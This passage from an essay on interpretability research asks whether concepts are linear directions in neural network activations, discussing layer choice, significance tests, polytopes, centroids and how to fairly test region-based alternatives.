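The choices of concept, model, layer and data can each change the answer. Two studies of language models may both examine "gender", but one may mean the difference between "king" and "queen" and the other a bias about nurses. New models keep replacing old ones, so evidence about one activation space may not apply to the next. In language models, the theory that predicts linear structure covers only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that experiments report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.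 They also describe a study in which linear relations tended to form between things that often appeared together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

A significance test doesn't remove the need for these choices. It may show that activations aren't random, but meaning could still lie in many structures other than directions, including curves and regions.

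Lee and colleagues list an earlier (2025) paper on centroids by the same group as a counterexample to linear representation. Its examples were handwritten digits in DINOv2 and the word "an" in GPT-2. But the 2026 version describes features as linear directions among centroids. So this work could count for or against linearity, depending on whether the claim is about activations or centroids.

A fair test of regions would need the same details and a limit on the number of regions. Researchers could choose the regions using one set of photographs, then test on new photographs whether those regions predict fur better than a single weighted sum does. On the original photographs, the regions would nearly always predict better because they are more flexible.

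The usual reply to the counterexamples is that linearity can be useful without being universal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. It cites the success of probes, steering and SAEs as evidence for linearity, and features that don't fit a single direction, such as circular ones, as evidence against it. An approximate claim can still be testable, because ε specifies how rough the approximation is allowed to be.

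The polytope account even gives a reason to expect the approximation to work, because a linear formula is exact inside one polytope and neighbouring polytopes usually differ only slightly. In the cat-and-car example, x − y − 3 gives the cat neuron's exact activation from (6, 0) to (12, 0), but at (3, 3) it gives −3 when the true value is 0. A researcher who reports a direction can measure the range over which it holds by checking it at weak and strong activations and on different kinds of image.

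A direction can be useful without being the complete representation of a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. The model may also represent refusal in other layers, or as a curved shape that nobody has looked for. Lee and colleagues note that researchers who try only linear methods can't rule out that a nonlinear one would have worked better.
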